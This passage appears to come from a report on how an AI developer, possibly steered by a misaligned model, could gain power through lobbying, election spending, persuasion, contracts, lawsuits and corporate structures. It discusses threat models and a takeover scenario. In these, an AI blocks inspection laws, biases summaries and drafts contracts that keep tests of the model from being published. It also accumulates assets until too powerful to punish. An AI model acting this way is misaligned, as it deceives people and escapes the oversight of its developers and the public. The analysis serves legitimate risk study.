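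Companies can also hire former officials, who know the procedures and the people. OpenAI's team of outside lobbyists grew from three in 2023 to 15, including the former senator Norm Coleman, according to *AI Lobby Expands*. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator brought in 24 percent less revenue when that senator left office. They knew as much about policy as before, so clients had apparently been paying for the connection. A company that relies on such lobbyists has to keep replacing them as their contacts leave office.

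### Two rival networks

The AI industry's two main super PAC networks wanted different laws. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. It wants one national framework that would override state laws (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). It announced commitments of $140 million but had raised a little over $75 million by June (WUWM, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*).

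Public First began a few months later to oppose it. Anthropic gave $20 million to an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a group with a fully funded policy staff can spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

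| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stricter rules, with states free to act until federal safeguards exist |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

NDTV Profit reported the spending and results. Together, the two networks spent about as much as Anthropic took in every 15 hours in the third quarter. Elon Musk alone put more than $445 million into the election. An AI-run company with Anthropic's income could therefore afford to outspend everyone in American politics, if its board agreed.

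### The Bores race

Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member and former data scientist at the software company Palantir, sponsored the state's RAISE Act. The law requires major AI developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents. In October 2025, he entered the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee was almost certain to win the general election.

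Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores. In an early advertisement, it argued that laws like his would create a chaotic patchwork of state rules. Other advertisements attacked his donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto executive later convicted of fraud, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 supporting Bores in 2022. Public First's advertisements presented Bores as a computer engineer who had seen the dangers of AI and done something about them.

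The two sides had spent more than $15 million by the day before the vote. Sledge puts the two networks' final total at $21.3 million, while NDTV Profit reports $8 million against Bores and $15 million for him. Two smaller super PACs spent nearly $4 million more to support Bores. On June 23, Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher.

Bores's defeat was probably Leading the Future's best-known success, but it is weak evidence that money decided the race, since super PACs spent far more supporting him than opposing him. The advertising also seems to have made him better known. Bores and the winner were both near the top of the last polls, and Bores might have lost even if neither side's super PACs had spent anything.

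Leading the Future may have cared more about influencing other politicians than about Bores himself. Before the vote, the researcher Molly White told WUWM that one junior congressman would have little effect on AI law, but that the winning side could use the result to threaten other candidates. If lawmakers quietly drop bills because they saw what happened to Bores, voting statistics won't show it.

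But the race also hurt the network. Many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman, who had already given $25 million that year, canceled a second gift of the same size. The investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, distanced himself in October. Safety advocates also raised more money to fight the network.

### The results of November 3

Both networks mostly stayed out of close races in the general election. Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million unspent.

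This makes its 41 winners less impressive. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes how such groups give fairly small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which earns some goodwill and raises the group's success rate. A donor who backed only candidates with a 90 percent chance of winning would pick about nine winners out of ten, even if the donations didn't change any results.

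By the morning after the vote, news organizations had called twelve of the competitive races in which crypto or AI groups had spent money. By White's count, the side they backed lost nine of them. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the $74.7 million came from the crypto industry, which spent more than $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. About $7 million came from AI groups.

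More than half of that $7 million went to supporting Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. White puts AI groups' spending on her at nearly $4.1 million. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives a higher figure, which includes spending by Building the Future, a newer super PAC with close links to Leading the Future.

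Public First did better in the races its donors cared about most. It helped Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written major state AI laws, win House seats, but several Republicans it supported lost.

Voters had turned against the industry during the year. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and that opposition to data centers helped shape some of the main races. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. WIRED also reported that 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, a figure repeated in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centers.

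The backlash doesn't explain every loss. Democrats did well almost everywhere, and Republicans without AI money lost too. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Musk spent roughly $224 million on Texas Republicans, who lost nearly all the statewide races. The money failed to save certain candidates, but the national swing was so strong that the results can't show how many votes the money changed.

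Leading the Future also has an easier task than its opponents. A new AI law has to pass both houses of Congress and survive a possible veto, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one. A misaligned AI whose main goal was to avoid inspection would only need to prevent new laws, at least at the federal level.

### What political money buys

Some research suggests that lobbying is one of the best investments a company can make. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) found that companies that lobbied for a 2004 US tax break saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. The law let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a much lower tax rate. It applied to companies whether or not they had lobbied, so each of them might have saved the same amount if it had left the lobbying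 to the others. The study therefore cannot show how much of the saving lobbying caused.

In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Karam Kang (2016) tried to estimate how much influence lobbying buys. She built a statistical model of how companies on both sides of federal energy bills spent money on lobbying in 2007 and 2008. Lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law only very slightly, yet the average return was over 130 percent, because the policies were worth so much to the companies.

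Studies of campaign advertising find much smaller effects. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising*, ran 59 randomized experiments with about 34,000 people, mostly during the 2016 presidential campaign. They showed some people real campaign advertisements and others unrelated ones. An advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish reliably from zero.

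*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on contact such as mail, phone calls and home visits. Its best estimate was that this contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. It found larger effects in primaries, where voters can't simply follow their party. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries for much the same reason. In one Montana primary, a Republican lost by 30 points after a super PAC spent $877,000 on ads for his opponent, though nobody knows what the margin would have been without them.

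Both sets of findings can be true, because a small change in the odds can be worth a lot of money when the stakes are high. Suppose an inspection rule would cost a developer $1 billion. If $5 million of lobbying reduces the rule's chance of passing from 50 to 49 percent, the company saves an average of $10 million, twice what it spent. Someone watching the vote would probably conclude that the lobbying had made no difference.

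Lobbying can also meet less resistance than campaign spending. A lobbyist who asks for a slightly narrower definition in a long bill may face no opposition, while a Senate candidate faces an opponent who also advertises, and most voters chose a party years ago. But lobbying often meets opposition too. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 randomly chosen policy issues in Washington, most of which had organized groups on both sides. The side with more money was not much more likely to win, and usually the policy did not change.

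Money does seem to buy meetings. In another study, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices to meet some local supporters. When offices were told that the supporters were donors, they offered a meeting with a member of Congress or a senior aide more than three times as often as when they weren't told. A meeting is far from enough to get a law passed, but it gives a lobbyist the chance to propose the narrower definition.

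An AI-run company could therefore expect good value from quiet lobbying on technical matters. Buying a majority in Congress would be much harder, and spending a hundred times more might backfire because voters would notice.

### What AI labor would add

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists mostly help lawmakers who already agree with them, by supplying research, draft text and arguments that an overworked office couldn't produce itself. If this is right, AI could make lobbying much more effective, because models can do this work cheaply.

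John Nay (2023) tested an early version of AI lobbying in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*. He gave an OpenAI model summaries of bills and descriptions of companies, asked whether each bill was relevant to the company, and had the model draft a letter to the bill's sponsor. The model judged relevance correctly about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 71 percent for answering "not relevant" every time. Today's models are far better at this sort of reading.

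A rich developer could already afford to pay people to read every bill in Congress. AI would be more useful for dealing with the thousands of state legislators and city councils that even large companies mostly ignore. If 43 cities are about to vote on data centers, an AI could read every council's minutes, work out what each member worries about and prepare a different offer for each city. A person would still have to attend the meetings, and residents may dislike even an offer tailored to them.

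AI can also write letters in ordinary people's voices. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2023) sent more than 30,000 messages to about 7,000 US state legislators, some written by students and others by the language model GPT-3. The legislators' response rate was less than two percentage points lower for the AI's messages than for the students'. Legislators might have become more suspicious of such messages since then.

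Officials have reason to suspect that mass public comments are fake. In 2017, a federal agency received about 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The broadband industry had paid for millions of them. A law-abiding company would have to find real people who agreed with it and help them write. Others would soon copy it, and once every interest group could send a million polite, well-informed letters, legislators would learn very little from them.

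Conversation with AI models may be more effective. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to AI models about 707 political issues, then measured how much their opinions had changed. Training a model for persuasion increased its effect by up to 51 percent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

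In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did. The AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The donations are better evidence than survey answers, because people had to give something up. But participants in an experiment have agreed to take part, while most voters ignore political messages or hang up on the caller. The participants also donated right after a conversation, whereas voters may cast their ballots a month later, after the other party's AI has tried to persuade them too.

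An AI developer has one advantage over other campaigners because people start conversations with its product themselves. It could train its chatbot to favor certain policies when users ask about them. Journalists and rivals could check for this by asking the chatbot the same questions thousands of times, and a company caught doing it would lose customers and the policy debate.

### A chief executive behind the throne

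*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a 2025 AI Futures Project scenario by Alex Kastner, describes a much larger political success. The chief executive of a fictional company, OpenBrain, has AI systems that secretly serve him and are three to six months ahead of any US rival's. Assuming AI itself doesn't take over, Kastner's team estimated a 2 to 20 percent chance that some chief executive uses AI to become a dictator.

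In early 2028, the company and its AI both lobby for a single national AI project, much like the one Kokotajlo suggested. The president uses an emergency production law to create it and presents it as a partnership of equals, but OpenBrain's model runs in every data center. The rival chief executives suspect a trick and demand tests. The model passes them, and officials attribute the complaints to envy.

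Later that year, almost everyone with political ambitions takes advice from the same AI. It writes the chief executive's speeches and posts, and it gives him and his allies better advice than it gives their opponents, whom it sometimes sabotages at important moments. It also runs or helps write the ranking software of most social networks, which it uses to spread flattering stories about him and bury unflattering ones.

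In one scenario, a politician close to the company's chief executive wins the presidency and makes the executive a special adviser. The executive gradually replaces the president's other advisers with people loyal to him. When the president mishandles a crisis, the executive resolves it, and Congress starts to repeal laws at his urging. Although he holds no elected office, foreign governments start negotiating with him first.

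The merger of the AI projects is the most plausible part of the scenario, because a president can do a lot without Congress. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told the *Financial Times* in July 2026 that US policy on AI already consisted largely of letters to individual companies instead of general rules. But the rivals in the scenario give up rather easily, whereas in 2026 OpenAI's backers and Anthropic were funding opposite sides of the same elections.

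Slanted news feeds and better speeches probably couldn't change a country so much either. *The Fox News Effect* (Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, 2007) compared US towns whose cable companies had introduced Fox News by 2000 with towns that didn't have it yet. The channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Fox News was fairly open about its politics, and a bias too subtle for anyone to notice would probably have a smaller effect on each viewer.

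Half a percentage point can still decide an election. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000, which gave him the presidency. But a bias that small helps only in nearly tied contests, and it couldn't create the nationwide personality cult that Kastner describes. His AI would have to be far more persuasive than any known medium, and people would have to keep trusting it while it rearranged their government.

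The plot depends less on public opinion than it first appears, because the chief executive never stands for election. He needs the trust of one president and no serious opposition. An AI that consistently gave the president excellent advice might achieve more than one that ran every social network in the country.

### If the AI is the one that benefits

Kastner accepts that outsiders could not tell whether his plotter was acting for himself or being used by an AI, but a human and an AI might want different things. A human plotter usually wants office or recognition eventually, and people can see him get it. A misaligned AI might be content with an extra year before safety reports are due, or a narrower definition of the models that inspectors may examine.

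The AI's developer would probably want both of these for ordinary business reasons. The AI could influence which of the company's many requests the lobbyists pressed hardest, without having to start a political campaign. These would be technical requests that few outsiders follow, and lobbying seems to work best on such requests.

The AI could not donate money itself, so it would depend on people who can change their minds. Brockman gave his own money to Leading the Future and stopped after his employees complained. If an AI had talked him into the gifts, it would have lost the second $25 million because of a dispute inside the company. Employees, unlike voters, may also know which recommendations came from the model.

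A law can last much longer than a model, because Congress can take decades to revisit a statute. An exemption from inspection would cover every later model the company built, even if those models had different goals from the original AI. In that case the exemption would be of little use to the original AI, but it would still make misalignment in the later models harder for people to detect.

An AI could also influence politics without lobbying. Suppose a congressional aide has an hour to prepare for a hearing on AI inspections and asks a chatbot to summarize a 300-page bill. If the chatbot's developer opposes the bill, the chatbot could describe the costs in detail and the benefits in one sentence, without saying anything false. The developer's lobbying reports would not show this, because no lobbyist was involved. The aide could ask a rival company's chatbot for a second summary, which would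 help unless both were biased the same way.

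## What could the company gain from contracts, lawsuits and its rights as a legal person?

A company that fails to stop a law in Congress can still challenge it in court, because a company is a legal person with many of the rights that protect human beings from the state. Judges and lawmakers gave companies these rights so that people could invest and trade safely, but a company has the same rights even if an AI makes its decisions.

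### What the rights protect

The most ordinary of these rights is enforcing contracts. If a supplier agrees to deliver chips in 2029 and then sells them to a rival, the company can sue for its losses. The company can therefore make plans that extend well beyond the time any one model is in use.

The US Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. A state that wanted a developer's data center would normally have to pay for it. But the government usually doesn't have to pay when a rule only makes property less valuable. If a new safety rule kept half of a $10 billion data center idle for a year, the developer would probably have to bear the loss.

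Trade secret law protects valuable information, such as a training method, as long as its owner keeps it secret. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property, so a government that publishes one may owe compensation. Secrecy stops rivals from copying a model, but also makes it harder for outside researchers to find out how the model came to behave as it does.

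A person can refuse to hand over some kinds of evidence that would incriminate her, but a company can't withhold its records for that reason, so investigators could demand the logs of everything a model had recommended. They would have more trouble getting the company's confidential exchanges with its lawyers, and a court might also protect drafts of legal advice that the lawyers had used the model to prepare.

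### Contracts that outlast the decision to sign

Suppose a hospital group signs a ten-year contract to run its records and scheduling on one developer's model for $20 million a year. After three years, a rival offers the same service for $14 million a year, which would save the group $42 million over the remaining seven years. Moving the records and retraining the staff would cost $30 million, so the group would gain by switching. But under the contract, the group would also owe $20 million for leaving early. That raises the cost of switching to $50 million, so the group stays. The fee applies even if everyone who signed the contract has since retired.

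An AI that drafted this contract could add terms that mattered more to it than the fee. The contract might give "successor models" the same access to patient records, so that the hospital would not have to approve each new version. It might also forbid the hospital to publish its own tests of the model. Database companies such as Oracle have long included a similar ban on publishing benchmark results in their licenses.

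Yampolskiy warns that an AI could draft contracts with backdoors that people would struggle to detect. But customers can have their own AI read the contract, and courts tend to interpret an unclear clause against the party that wrote it. An AI would probably do better with a clear clause that the customer's lawyers thought unimportant.

Exclusive contracts can also weaken the alternatives to a developer's model. If a state's schools agree to use only one developer's model, teachers and software suppliers learn to work with that model, and rivals lose the chance to improve theirs on schoolwork. When the contract ends, the rivals' offers may be worse than they would have been without it.

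A customer can still break a contract, because US courts usually make the party that breaks it pay damages and rarely force it to keep performing. The federal government has even more freedom. Its contracts normally let it cancel whenever it finds this convenient, and it then pays for the work done but not for the profits the supplier had expected.

The government's attempt to stop using Anthropic's models in February 2026 gave some idea of how much its agencies depended on them. Several agencies stopped using Claude within hours or days, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). One of Anthropic's partners moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. The Defense Department, which had used Claude since 2024, gave itself six months to replace it. President Trump threatened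 Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that time.

Apparently, customers can leave quickly if they use a model as a general assistant, but take much longer if they have built other systems around it. Security checks add to the delay. Anthropic was vetted for 18 months before it could support top secret projects, and a new supplier might face something similar. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic he had many other vendors to choose from, so the military's dependence on Anthropic may have lasted months rather than years.

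### Lawsuits and delay

A lawsuit can take years, but a company may get much of what it wants within weeks if a judge issues a preliminary injunction, which suspends a law or government decision until the court rules on the case. The company usually has to show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and that the injunction would be fair to the other side and the public. Whoever loses can appeal and ask for a stay, which pauses a ruling or government decision while a court reviews it.

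xAI sought an injunction against a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they use to train their models. It sued in December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation and forced it to speak against its will. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, largely because xAI had not identified specific secrets that the summary would reveal. The law stayed in force while the case continued.

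A company can gain time even from a case it loses. In 2011, the tobacco company Philip Morris used an investment treaty to challenge Australia's law on plain cigarette packaging. New Zealand's government held back its own law to see how the case turned out. The arbitrators dismissed the claim in 2015, and New Zealand passed its law the following year. If an AI mainly wanted a few more years before inspections began, a case like this could be worth bringing even with little chance of winning.

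Yampolskiy imagines an AI that overwhelms its opponents with frivolous lawsuits, much as hackers overload a website with traffic. A large developer could afford this. At Anthropic's recent rate of sales, a $20 million legal bill would equal less than three hours of revenue. Each side in a US case normally pays its own lawyers, so a small nonprofit could run out of money before it won.

But Yampolskiy is mistaken when he says that a corporation can act as its own lawyer. US federal courts require companies to appear through a licensed lawyer, who signs the filings and can be punished by a judge for baseless claims. To file a thousand weak lawsuits, an AI would have to find many lawyers willing to risk their careers. Bringing one respectable challenge to the rule that mattered most would be safer and might delay that rule just as long.

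### Anthropic against the Defense Department

Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked for a new contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

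On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would name it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive work. He also said he might instead declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused two days later.

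On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. The department later issued formal designations under two laws.

On March 9, Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington. It made similar claims in both cases, saying the government had punished the company for its speech, given it no proper chance to respond, gone beyond what the laws allowed and lacked evidence for its decision.

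| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct can create a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | March 26: the government must suspend its measures | April 8: the designation stays in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: Anthropic wins on most claims | September 25: the government wins, two judges to one |
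| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the government | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. In her main ruling, she found that officials had wanted to make a public example of a company that had criticized them. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo written after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic showed that it could not access or change a model once the military had installed it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had written the memo told Amodei they were "very close" to a deal.

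Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and its claims against agencies that had taken only temporary action or no action. The ruling also leaves the Defense Department free to buy its AI from another supplier.

In April, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It upheld the designation in September.

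The second law covers anyone who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority decided that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that the law applies to what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the supplier's motive. The judges thought the department could reasonably worry that a defense system running on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. They also found that the department excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its public statements.

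Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. She argued that Congress passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries and did not have in mind an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

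On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail. But in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which is critical of the ruling, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives this one a better chance than usual because of the dissent and the conflict with the California decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case. Until it does, the military can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work.

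Anthropic still gained a lot from the lawsuits. It told the California court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers had raised concerns with it. The injunction let those customers keep buying. Nobody can know how many would otherwise have left, but five months of protection was valuable to a company growing so fast.

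If a misaligned AI had been steering the company, the same order would have protected the AI's source of income. That risk is a poor reason to weaken the right to sue, because a government that could ruin any developer it disliked might use that power against the most cautious ones. In this case, Anthropic was defending limits on how the military could use its model, and the California judge found that officials had broken the law.

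The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could help officials who distrusted a model, because they wouldn't have to prove that its developer meant any harm. But if a model is excluded from military work, its developer can still sell it to almost everyone else. Both courts considered what Anthropic might do to Claude, and neither had to decide what the government could do about a model that had acquired a harmful goal without its developer's knowledge.

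### A company with no owners

The people who own and direct a company can overrule an AI that relies on the company's rights. Shawn Bayern, whose work Yampolskiy drew on, described a possible way to remove the owners. It uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. An LLC can set most of its own rules in a contract called an operating agreement.

As Yampolskiy relates, Bayern's scheme has four steps:

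1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement for it.
3. The agreement commits the LLC to do whatever a certain piece of software decides.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

If the law still recognized the company after the fourth step, the software would in effect have its own legal person. Through the company, it could own property, hire people, sue, and set up more LLCs run by other software. Bayern's example was a program that runs a Bitcoin vending machine business.

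Lynn LoPucki thought such "algorithmic entities" would be dangerous. People might create them out of curiosity, to avoid liability or to finance terrorism. The software might have no sympathy for the people it harmed. Police could not threaten it with jail, and it would have no friends or relatives to shame it into stopping. It could also copy itself into a new company in another jurisdiction, in as little as an hour and for as little as $70, so a court that closed one company would leave the others running.

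Critics say courts wouldn't accept the fourth step. Many states follow a model law under which an LLC must close down after 90 days without a member. Bayern argued that an operating agreement could override this rule, or that two LLCs could each become the other's sole member. The lawyer Matthew Scherer answered in 2019 that judges should not read laws written for human businesses in a way that gives software a legal status no legislature intended. His argument seems more likely to persuade a judge, especially if the company had harmed someone. But no prominent court case has tested the scheme, and an ownerless company might operate for years before anyone sued it.

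Yampolskiy doubted that legislatures would act, because they would have to change company law in many jurisdictions. Several US states have since passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) forbid the state to grant personhood to AI, and North Dakota (2023) excludes AI from the legal definition of a person. A 2025 Ohio bill went further, proposing to stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers.

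The laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah may not stop Bayern's scheme, because the LLC would be the legal person and the software would only direct its actions. A law aimed at the scheme would have to require every company to have a living human somewhere up its chain of ownership. By contrast, Wyoming and Tennessee recognize decentralized autonomous organizations, whose members can govern them through software instead of human managers.

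An ownerless company would be a weak substitute for an AI developer. It would start with only the money its founder gave it, and it would have to pay someone else for access to an AI model. If its agreement put a particular commercial model in charge, the company would lose its manager when the developer retired that model. If the agreement named the developer's latest model instead, each new version would take over the company with whatever goals it had.

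### Registered companies for AI agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company for AI agents, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run.

They start with the problem of working out which AI did what. In their example, an AI app offers to speed up a user's home internet, and the user accepts. The app makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the new setup has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one made the decision.

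Arbel and colleagues say that in a case like this, the law needs a way to identify the person responsible for an AI's action, which they call thin identity. It also needs a way to identify which AIs belong together as one agent with consistent goals, which they call thick identity. Without that, a penalty might fall on the wrong AI and deter nobody.

An A-corp would have its own digital certificate, and no contract or payment would count as the company's act without it. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited powers to other AIs. A public registry would list those powers, showing, for instance, that one agent could commit the company to spend up to $10,000 until a certain date. Anyone dealing with the agent could check these limits immediately, as a shop checks a credit card. AIs that took important economic actions would have to register,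 and businesses would have to verify them.

This would establish thin identity directly, since every certificate leads to a human owner. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop through competition. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so an AI manager would share control only with AIs that wanted the same things. If a manager chose badly, other AIs would spend its company's money on their own projects, and such companies would eventually fail. The surviving companies would obey the law to avoid paying damages, even if they didn't care about the law.

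LoPucki thought the law couldn't deter algorithmic entities because they have only their resources to lose. Arbel and colleagues think the prospect of losing those resources would deter them. Their argument is persuasive for an AI that expects to use its money for years, but weaker for one that expects its developer to replace it soon or that can achieve its goal with a single harmful act.

They also consider the worry that an A-corp would give resources to a treacherous AI, one that behaves well only until it is strong enough to misbehave, and they offer four replies. First, an A-corp's assets would be visible, so the state could confiscate them and shut the company down. Second, an AI that could get rich lawfully would have less reason to break the rules. Third, A-corps that did well under the existing order would help defend it against rogue A-corps. Fourth, AI managers would develop methods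 for checking the AIs under them, and people could use the same methods to check the managers.

### Would this catch an AI inside an ordinary company?

The first reply depends on knowing which assets the AI controls. If a model steered its developer into buying a gas plant, land records and the company's accounts would already show the plant as the company's, bought with the board's approval. No AI would need a certificate, because the human directors would have made the decision. A registry could therefore record an AI agent's order for office chairs but not a model's role in persuading the board to spend $2 billion.

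The state would also need a legal reason to seize the plant. It can take the proceeds of a crime, or take assets to collect a debt or a fine, but a company commits no crime by following an AI's good advice. Confiscating the plant would hurt the shareholders, who may have known nothing about the model's aims. If officials only suspected the model, they would have to buy the plant at a fair price, and the company could spend the money on another one.

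The registry would be more useful if it covered advice. For every large purchase, companies could record which model screened the options, what it left out and what it recommended. An investigator could then compare thousands of records to see whether close decisions kept favoring the model's own access or freedom. But somebody independent would have to keep the records, since a company that relied on its model for everything else might also let it maintain the logs.

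The second reply is less reassuring when the AI is inside a developer. Arbel and colleagues point out that A-corps would give misaligned agents a predictable way to "steadily accumulate assets". An AI with modest goals might be content with that and never cause trouble. An AI that wanted far more than it could get lawfully would also have good reason to accumulate assets within the law, but only until its company was too powerful to punish.

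## Would owners, lenders, customers or rivals stop it?

An old objection in online debates about AI risk is that an AI couldn't build another Apple or Intel within a few years without its creators noticing. On this view, money is hard to use well because a large company needs employees, suppliers and a lot of trial and error. An AI that hired people through front companies would leave many traces, and its creators would be examining its goals the whole time.

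The objection that these groups would step in is a good one if the AI grows rich in secret. But if the AI works through its developer, the growth appears in the developer's quarterly results, and most people who notice it are pleased. In one reply to the objection, a hypothetical hedge fund run by an AI buys companies and gets them to hand more of their decisions to AI. The decisions improve and the companies' shares rise. It is hard to see why shareholders would vote to reverse this, or why a lawmaker would campaign against it.

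The point about examining the AI's goals is weaker now because it assumed that people could read a program's aims in its code. Nobody can yet do that reliably with a model's weights, so people would have to judge the AI by its results, which would look excellent.

### Who controls the boards

Owners act mainly through the board, which can dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon or order the company to stop using a model. At three large developers, ordinary shareholders have little say over who is on the board.

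| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Listed in November 2026 | Not listed | Listed since 2012 |
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation | Public benefit corporation | Ordinary corporation |
| Who chooses the directors | A trust chooses most, and the founders' votes decide the rest | A nonprofit foundation | Mark Zuckerberg's votes |
| Do they gain if the company's value rises? | The trust doesn't, but the founders do | Yes | Yes |

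A public benefit corporation must balance its shareholders' profits against a public purpose written into its charter. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how this differs from an ordinary company. Musk offered so much more than Twitter was worth that its directors had a duty to accept, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's board would have had more freedom to refuse.

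The same freedom would let directors give up profits to investigate a model they distrusted, but it doesn't oblige them to. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor, told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Switching off a very profitable adviser on a suspicion would be costly. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a board for striking the wrong balance between profit and public benefit. Anthropic's listing made suing easier, because a group of shareholders now needs $2 million of shares instead of 2 percent of the company. But a court would probably side with directors who had informed themselves and had no personal interest in the decision.

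Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees and holds a single share that brings them no money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. However, it chooses only three of the seven alone. The other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold a majority of those shareholders' votes. The trust nominates the seventh, who also needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. In a dispute with the founders, the trust could therefore count on only three of the seven board votes. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust also has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive.

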